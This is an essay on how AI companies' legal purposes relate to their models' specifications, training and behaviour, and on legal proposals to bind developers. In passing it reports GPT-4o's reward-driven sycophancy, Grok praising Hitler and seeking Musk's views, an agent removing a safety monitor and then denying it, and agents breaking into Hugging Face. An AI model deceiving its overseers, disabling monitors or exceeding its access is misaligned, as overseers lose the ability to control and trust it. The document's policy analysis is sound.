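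Engineers then train the model by collecting examples of good answers and building reward signals, which score the model's attempts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then compares pairs of answers to produce the scores. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the text of its safety rules before it answers.

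Companies keep these examples and scores secret. A court could order a developer to produce them, and an attorney general could demand them in an investigation, but a stockholder who used Delaware's inspection right would mostly get board minutes and similar papers. Even full access might not settle much, because the reward often comes from another trained model, and an expert would have to run that model on many answers to learn which kinds it scores highly.

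In April 2025, a reward signal unintentionally led one of OpenAI's models to depart from the Spec, which barred sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' documents, notes that an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, excessively sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in trials seemed to like it, so the company released the update. Managers probably did not want the model to flatter users, but they did want a product that people liked, and that commercial aim influenced the training more directly than the mission did.

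Anyone with an account, including an attorney general's staff, can test a released model's behaviour, but tests seldom show what caused it. If ChatGPT recommends a paid plan, the cause could be a hidden instruction, a badly chosen reward or a pattern it learned from advertising copy. Models under the same Spec can also behave differently. On 29 October 2026, the day it issued the latest Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans but left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

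### What the two companies ask of their models

OpenAI once listed its mission among its models' objectives. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the 2024 draft, included "Benefit humanity" alongside assisting users. OpenAI had reversed this by the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), which gave the mission in its preamble but then stated that the model "should never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity" unless someone explicitly told it to.

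OpenAI's reason was that a model that followed only instructions it assessed as good for society would have the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company therefore treats benefiting humanity as its own goal. The model follows a chain of command in which the Spec's fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's other instructions, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. The mission affects the model's behavior only when a rule is ambiguous and its purpose might help settle the meaning.

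The latest Spec keeps this structure and arranges it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the philosophy much the same. He regrets that OpenAI removed a section headed "love humanity", which the company had classed as guidance on style. Users could already override that section, so removing it may change little, but the removal is striking because OpenAI's certificate commits the company to benefiting humanity.

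Anthropic's constitution describes Claude as an embodiment of the company's mission. Anthropic hopes Claude will share the concern behind that mission, that the arrival of very powerful AI should go well for the world. It expects Claude to serve the mission mostly by doing good work for the people who use it, and does not ask Claude to pursue that outcome by whatever means seem best. During the present period, it wants Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, ahead even of Claude's broader ethics. The constitution paraphrases the mission as ensuring that the world passes safely through the transition to transformative AI. It does not repeat the public benefit stated in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, and no clause connects the two documents.

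Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its models to make money for it. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec prohibited the model from pursuing "revenue or upsell" for the company. In the Spec's example, a user who was short of money wondered whether to upgrade from the free plan, and the right answer compared the plans and added that the free one might be enough. In March 2026 OpenAI described the same rule as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Anthropic writes that good work by Claude supports the company's commercial success, which the company believes helps its mission, but that Claude need not share this belief and should not value the success for its own sake.

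Both companies still want protection from harm. OpenAI listed maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals behind the 2025 Spec, meaning avoiding legal and reputational damage. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm its conduct could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people. These requests are reasonable, but they could be read in a self-serving way. A frank answer about a developer's safety record might damage its reputation, and engineers decide in training how much that should count.

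OpenAI's ban on selling also covers only its own products and those of other companies that provide such models. In another example from the 2025 Spec, a shop instructs the model not to mention competitors and to steer customers back to the shop's goods, and the model complies. Much of what OpenAI's models do each day serves the purposes of other businesses, whatever the certificate requires of OpenAI's directors.

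### Grok and the search for truth

Elon Musk has promoted xAI's chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking". This echoes the purpose in xAI's registration, which according to the Future of Life Institute was to deepen "understanding of the universe". The company used the same language in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to each conversation. A change to a system prompt takes effect at once and requires no new training. xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation more than a year before Grok's instructions caused a scandal in July 2025.

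In early July, after Musk had complained about Grok's answers, xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction.

Four days later the company apologised and said that an update had brought outdated instructions back into use for sixteen hours, and that the underlying model had not caused the problem. The instructions described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" and encouraged it to offend politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok therefore echoed extremist users when it should have refused to answer them.

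The word "truth" was in Grok's instructions the whole time, but it did not prevent this. Grok could not use it to tell a suppressed fact from a popular lie, but could easily follow the request to match a post's tone. Benefit corporation status might not have helped either, because an edit to a few lines of instructions might never have reached the board.

That same week, users noticed that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a contested question. According to xAI, nobody had told Grok to do this. The model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and inferred from who built it that its owner's opinion was relevant. It therefore searched for the views of the company or of Musk "so it can align itself with the company". This is a poor way to look for truth. xAI changed the instructions to stop it.

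### How closely models follow their documents

*SpecEval* tested whether 16 models from six developers behave as their developers say they should. Its researchers split the developers' published documents into more than 100 separate statements, used AI to write prompts that tested each one, and had AI models judge the answers. As a minimum standard, they checked whether a company's models followed its rules when judged by that company's own models, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. This method may miss some violations, because a judge can share the blind spots of a model from the same developer.

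A model can also fail because its instructions conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts. They started from a list of about 3,300 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two of them. For instance, a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions sets business success against fairness. They gave the requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

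The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often on requests where the models disagreed sharply as on other requests. When every model trained on a document breaks it in the same place, the most likely explanation is that the document contradicts itself there or requires something the models were not trained to do. The three AI judges agreed only moderately about which answers complied, so even a long and detailed specification leaves much open to interpretation. The requests were deliberately hard, so these figures do not show how often models go wrong in ordinary use.

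OpenAI's own tests are more encouraging. OpenAI released Model Spec Evals with its March 2026 explanation of the Spec. The evals are a set of scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. OpenAI reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but acknowledged that a small part of it came from judging older models by rules written after their release.

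Yet when OpenAI issued the new Spec in October, it repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). An average score across many scenarios can rise while a failure like this remains possible, and one such failure may matter more to the public than thousands of well-judged answers about tobacco or tax.

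OpenAI gives several reasons why training fails to produce the intended behavior. Training can lag behind a revision of the Spec, and it can accidentally teach the opposite of what the company wants. No training can cover every situation that hundreds of millions of users will create. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in a new situation. A company would face all of these problems even if its directors were sincerely committed to its legal purpose.

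These tests measure how closely a model agrees with the specification. Even a score of 100% would show only that OpenAI had built what its employees wrote down, and would leave open whether that serves the purpose of benefiting humanity.

### Whether "benefit humanity" can be a training target

Some people conclude that a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity can never shape a model, because training requires a judgment about which of two answers is better. If a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, one answer might give a competent plan, while another first asks the user to justify selling a product that kills people. A person grading them on benefit to humanity could prefer the second because of the deaths, or the first because adults should make their own choices. OpenAI's Spec calls for the plan without moralizing. That rule comes from the company's views about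 intellectual freedom, and a different company could derive the opposite rule from the same mission.

OpenAI largely accepts the point. It wrote in the 2025 Spec that its overarching goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict. It has also argued that greater intelligence will not solve this, since a smarter model still has to put some values ahead of others. Another of its arguments is that a single rule to be helpful and safe would give people nothing specific to debate.

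An experiment at Anthropic shows that the strong form of the claim is wrong. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on a constitution that came down to one idea, doing what is best for humanity. The largest models learned from it to be broadly harmless, and their answers expressed no interest in goals such as gaining power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. A vague purpose can therefore serve as a training target, but the model's interpretation of it depends on all its training data, and the company cannot predict how the model will treat the would-be tobacco seller.

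Defenders of broad purposes can also point out that the law often governs people through vague standards. Drivers must take reasonable care and directors must act in good faith. No statute lists what these duties require in every situation, so courts work it out case by case. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law, since the document pairs its principles with examples of right and wrong answers. Anthropic relies even more on judgment, and much of its constitution explains the company's reasons so that Claude can apply them to cases nobody foresaw.

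The comparison with law is sound for the wording but weaker on who interprets it. A driver accused of carelessness does not decide his own case, but a developer writes its specification, interprets it, trains the model and usually evaluates the results. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that because the public interest has no agreed definition, it matters a great deal who decides what it requires and how others can challenge them. Companies have invited the public to contribute. In 2023, for example, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for Claude and vote on them. Cohen and Suzor observe that in such exercises the company generally still controls which questions it asks and which answers it adopts.

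Courts have also decided many cases about reasonable care but almost none about a PBC's duty to balance interests. A judge is therefore unlikely to deduce from a company's certificate of incorporation how it should reward its models in training. The judge could more easily ask whether the directors knew what the company was training its models to do, whether they had read the test results, and how they responded to bad ones.

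### When the company drifts and when the model does

A model can harm the public by doing what its company wants or by departing from it. Suppose OpenAI's managers rewrote the Spec so that ChatGPT favoured advertisers in its answers, and the model learned to do so perfectly. The model would pass every adherence test. A legal purpose is meant for this kind of case. People made the decision and probably left records of their reasons, and someone with standing could ask a court whether the decision was compatible with OpenAI's mission.

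By contrast, the company did not want the agent to remove the safety monitor, or the agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no wording in its certificate could have corrected this behavior. A purpose imposed by law can only push directors to take more care, for instance by paying for more tests, slowing down training or holding back a release. OpenAI's mission-only clause should make such precautions easier to approve. They make unintended behavior less likely, but nobody has yet found a training method that reliably makes a model behave as intended in every situation.

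An incident can result from both a company's deliberate choice and a model's unexpected response to it. OpenAI chose to reward GPT-4o for what users liked, and the model learned to flatter them, which OpenAI did not want. xAI wanted Grok to be provocative but did not want it to praise Hitler. An attorney general applying a purpose clause would need the training records or the old instructions to separate the company's choice from the accident. xAI's own explanation of the Grok incident changed the apparent cause from one set of instructions to another within a week.

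Rules that keep a model under its company's control can make the company more dangerous if it departs from its purpose. In the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI added a rule that GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. No developer or user can override this rule. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, GPT's own judgment does not take precedence over the legitimate decisions of those responsible for governing it, even when GPT is confident. The rule is a sensible response to agents that disable their monitors, but it also leaves GPT offering little resistance if those people misuse their authority, unless their actions don't count as "legitimate" or another fixed rule forbids them.

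Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse a seriously unethical request even from Anthropic, and must refuse to help anyone, including the company, seize power illegitimately. But Claude may only object or decline, not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, or resist being retrained or shut down. Anthropic's reason is that training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude, so people need to be able to correct it. A company that had abandoned its mission could use the same power to train Claude to stop refusing. The law would not let anyone defend the model in its own name, so a director, an employee or a public official would have to object.

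## Proposals to set AI developers' purposes by law

OpenAI and Anthropic drafted their own purposes, and xAI dropped its purpose without asking anyone outside the company. Congress could instead give every large developer a purpose that no board can amend. The most detailed bill of this kind dates from 2018 and covers large companies in general.

### A federal charter for large companies

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced the Accountable Capitalism Act in August 2018. Warren's office (2018) presented it as a way to end "the grip of shareholder value maximization". The bill died in committee (LegiScan, 2018). Warren reintroduced it in 2024, three weeks before that Congress ended, and it did not advance (Warren, 2024).

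*The Accountable Capitalism Act* covers companies organised under a state's law that take in more than $1 billion a year. Each would need a charter from a new Office of United States Corporations, in addition to its state charter. If a company failed to get one, federal law would stop treating it as a corporation. The bill's original text already included this penalty (Warren, 2018).

Congress would make it the company's purpose to create "a material positive impact on society" through its operations as a whole. Directors would have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects, but would not have to put any interest first. This is close to the B Lab model that xAI adopted in 2023, and it has the same weakness in enforcement. Only the company itself, holders of 2% of a class of its shares, or holders of 5% of its parent could sue over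 the duty. The company would owe no damages for failing to benefit the public.

The reference to a class of shares would apparently let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sue to enforce the federal duty, because the Trust owns the only Class T share and so holds 100% of that class. Delaware's thresholds seem to exclude the Trust.

The bill might do harm at OpenAI because it overrides any state certificate of incorporation that contradicts the federal duty. OpenAI's certificate has a clause requiring that only the mission be considered on safety and security, and a court could well decide that the weaker federal duty to balance interests displaces that clause.

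Other parts of the bill are more precise. Employees would elect at least 40% of the directors, and a company that broke this rule for 180 days would pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each day. Directors and senior officers would have to keep their shares for five years. Employee directors might represent worried safety researchers, but also colleagues waiting to sell their shares, as many at OpenAI were in November 2023.

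The attorney general of any state where a company does business could ask the new office to revoke the company's charter. Companies could therefore not escape by moving to another state, as the sugar and oil trusts did when they moved to New Jersey in the 1890s. The office would consider whether the company had committed "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that did significant harm, and whether it had dealt with the causes. A developer that rushed out a dangerous model without breaking any law would be unlikely to lose its charter, however badly it served the public.

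### Charters and licences for AI developers

In 2025, while two state attorneys general were deciding OpenAI's future, Frazier proposed a federal charter for frontier labs, the developers of the most capable AI. He argues that states lack the resources for such decisions and may reach conflicting ones, and that when the law is unclear, big companies can take a chance on strained readings of it. Under his plan, a single authority "such as Congress" would approve each lab's corporate structure and pay for enough oversight to hold the lab to its mission. A specialised agency could do this better than Congress, which seems a poor choice because legislators who approved companies one by one in the nineteenth century often sold or traded their approval.

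Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter resembles the one a national bank needs to operate. Federal examiners visit these banks regularly and can restrict what they do. Every AI company doing business in the United States would need Jayapal's charter, so the requirement could also cover foreign developers with American customers. Warren's definition excludes those developers.

Christopher Marquis suggested a more modest reform in Basis Point Insight. States would require public benefit corporations to commit to specific, measurable objectives with deadlines, which might include testing every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. But a company that disliked its objectives could give up its benefit status, as xAI did, unless the state also made that harder.

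Most activity in Congress concerns products and conduct. Bullis counted dozens of AI bills by September (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). One measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The closest to a licence is a Senate draft (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would put AI companies under a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against harming others. A bipartisan House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

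| Proposal | Who sets the purpose or rule | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Capitalism Act | Congress | Large shareholders, and a federal office if a state petitions it | Court order, or loss of the charter for illegal misconduct |
| Frazier's charter | The company, with federal approval of its structure | One federal authority | Not specified |
| Jayapal's charter | The federal government, through the terms of the charter | The federal government | Exclusion from the American market |
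| Senate draft | Congress | The federal government | A block on the model |
| Lieu's bill | Congress | Department of Homeland Security | A shutdown order |

An official applying the last two would have to judge whether a model is dangerous, which is difficult, but nobody would have to determine what a company's directors sincerely believed about humanity.

### Holding companies to their own safety plans

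California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not give developers a purpose either. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

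The company must then follow what it has published. If its framework promises that outside experts will test each new frontier model before release, and it releases one without that test, California's attorney general would only have to prove that the test did not happen. Only he can sue, and he can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Both provisions help the attorney general, who would otherwise know only what the company chose to publish.

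A company can make its framework hard to violate by promising less, for example by saying only that it will "consider" outside testing. It can also weaken an existing framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Or it can keep its stronger promises out of the document that the state enforces, as OpenAI did with its separate, weaker framework for California. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum contents for frameworks and by treating every published safety commitment as part of the framework.

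The fine is also small. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone would not make a profitable release unprofitable, though several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company had ignored its own safety plan could hurt its reputation with customers.

SB 53 may not last in its present form. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The public might gain if Congress replaced SB 53 with a power to block unsafe models, but the override alone would leave developers free to ignore their frameworks again.

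### Shareholders and securities law

According to Lévesque, critics of the listed companies can already use shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law places on public companies.

Activists can buy shares, question directors at the annual meeting and in some cases put a proposal to a vote. Anthropic's founders can outvote activists, but activists can still embarrass the company, which may matter because it recruits engineers by appealing to its principles.

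Securities law lets regulators fine a company for misleading investors about something important, and lets investors who lost money as a result sue for damages. If a developer told investors that a safety committee approved every release, then released a model the committee had never seen, regulators and investors could both act. But they would be enforcing the accuracy of the statement, and the company could protect itself by saying less. Courts usually treat a vague aspiration such as benefiting humanity as "puffery", a statement too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

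Plaintiffs in other cases can still use a company's required disclosures as evidence. In an amendment to its S-1 on 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Two days later, four nonprofits quoted the warning in a lawsuit against the company.

### The suit to halt frontier development

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two SpaceX companies, and OpenAI's company and Foundation in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The plaintiffs want a judge in San Francisco to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026).

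California's unfair competition law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A breach of almost any other law counts as unlawful, so plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce rules they could not enforce directly. They must have lost money or property because of the practice, but in 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter it. This may let the nonprofits sue without owning the stock that Delaware's PBC statute requires of plaintiffs.

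Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

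The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety.

The hacking claim looks the most promising because intrusions have happened and the law already forbids unauthorised access. But computer crime laws usually require someone to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI can answer that nobody there meant its agents to break into Hugging Face. The claim against self-improving AI is harder because no familiar statute explicitly forbids it. Much of the complaint relies on the executives' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These warnings help to show that the companies foresaw the danger, but predicting harm is not in itself illegal.

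A judge would also hesitate to supervise research at five companies and would have to define which models count as frontier models. An order to stop particular tests until monitoring works would be easier to justify than a general halt. The suit has an advantage over any attempt to enforce a purpose clause because the plaintiffs can make the same claims against Meta as against OpenAI.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is seeking a narrower restriction. He sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after that request and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI was still dealing with the July break-in, so it might have paused anyway. But if the request influenced the decision,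 an ordinary product safety suit had more effect than anyone can show the mission-only clause has had.

### Why one careful company may not be enough

Swenson (2026) noted in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that some chief executives support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. An invented example shows why a company that agrees may still not slow down alone. Firms A and B can each release a risky model now or delay it. The figures are their profits, and the public avoids the harm only if both delay.

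| | B releases | B delays |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 80, B earns 20 |
| A delays | A earns 20, B earns 80 | Each earns 45, and nobody is harmed |

A firm that cares only about profit will release whether its rival releases or delays. Releasing earns the firm 50 instead of 20 if the rival releases, and 80 instead of 45 if the rival delays.

Suppose the law gives A a public purpose, and A's directors sincerely value avoiding the harm at 100. B is still an ordinary firm, so A's directors expect it to release its model. If A delays, it loses 30 and the harm happens anyway. The directors would still release A's model even if they valued avoiding the harm at a million, because A cannot prevent it. A court could hardly find that they had violated A's purpose by doing so.

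If B's directors have the same purpose and are equally sincere, each board would delay if it were sure the other would. If B delays, delaying is worth 145 to A (its profit of 45 plus the 100 it places on avoiding the harm), and releasing is worth 80. But if B releases, A does better by releasing, which is worth 50 to it, than by delaying, which is worth 20. Let p be the chance that B delays. Delaying is worth 145p + 20(1 − p) to A, and releasing is worth 80p + 50(1 − p), so A does better by delaying only when p is above 30/95, or about 32%. Two well-meaning boards could therefore both release if they distrust each other.

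AI developers could try to agree to hold back products, but American antitrust law restricts such deals between competitors. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development.

A law requiring both firms to delay would remove the need for them to trust each other, but only if breaking the law cost a firm more than it gained. A firm that releases while its rival obeys earns an extra 35. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 70. The regulator also needs a clear definition of a risky model, a way to detect secret use of one, and a test for when the delay can end. With these in place, the law would work on firms that care only about profit. If a law gave both firms a public purpose but didn't require them to delay, each board would have to guess whether the other firm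 would delay.

Developers abroad are harder to restrain. If a third firm releases the same model from a country where the law does not apply, A and B lose money and the harm still happens. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has spread across the Global South. Congress could keep such a company's services out of the American market, but it could not stop people elsewhere from running models they had downloaded. Restraining foreign developers would take an agreement between governments, or control over something those developers need, such as advanced chips.

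The example assumes that one firm's delay achieves nothing. That is realistic for a dangerous ability that any leading developer could release, but not for accidents inside a single company. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by stopping its own test, whatever its competitors were doing. A purpose that binds one firm can reduce such risks, and directors who ignore these risks cannot blame their rivals.

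### Objections to a mandated purpose

The first difficulty with Warren's approach is that the purpose is vague, since almost any successful company can claim a positive impact on society. Congress could address this by adding a few specific duties to the broad purpose, such as outside testing before each release. But Freddie Mac's purchases in 2003 suggest that companies will meet a precise target as cheaply as they can. Regulators would have to revise the duties often and check whether they reduced any danger.

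An agency that charters AI companies would also depend on them for expertise, and they would lobby it as Fannie Mae lobbied its regulator. Dividing enforcement among several bodies reduces this risk. Under Warren's bill, any state where a company operates could petition the federal office, which would have to rule on the petition but could reject it. Just Security recommends independent oversight bodies that can make binding decisions. The companies would not choose the members, and the money would come from an industry-wide fund. Its example is Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, though Meta is still the board's only funder.

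Others fear that companies would leave. A critic of Warren's bill, quoted by BookWeb, said workers would have "no jobs instead of jobs with wages she thinks are too low". Because the bill covers only companies organised under state law, a developer might try to reincorporate abroad. The bill would let the new office write rules against deliberate avoidance. Tying the charter to sales in the United States, as Jayapal proposes, is a better answer, because few developers would give up American customers to escape a charter. Founders of new companies might still choose to start elsewhere.

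The most serious objection to a federal charter is that it could give the government political control over a company. The supply-chain label that the government put on Anthropic in February 2026 suggests how real that risk is. If Anthropic had needed a federal charter, officials could have threatened its existence as a corporation. Under Warren's bill, the president could dismiss the head of the chartering office at any time. An article on LexBlog argues that even a stricter benefit corporation law could not protect a company from overwhelming government pressure. Defenders of a charter can reply that the government punished Anthropic without one, and that a good statute would make revoking a charter harder than issuing a label. Warren's bill requires a petition from a state before a charter can be revoked, delays the revocation for a year and allows a court to review it. The bill would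 be safer if it also required proof of illegal misconduct, which the head of the office would only have to consider.

A mandated purpose could also threaten free speech if officials used it to punish answers they disliked. Just Security gives the example of Gabon, which suspended Facebook and TikTok partly over the "spread of false information". Warren's bill raises a separate problem because it would require 75% of shareholders and directors to approve political spending, which the US Supreme Court has protected for corporations since 2010. Rules about testing, security and the timing of releases are easier to defend, since they govern what a company does rather than what its models may say. A charter law could bar officials from holding a model's lawful political answers against its developer.
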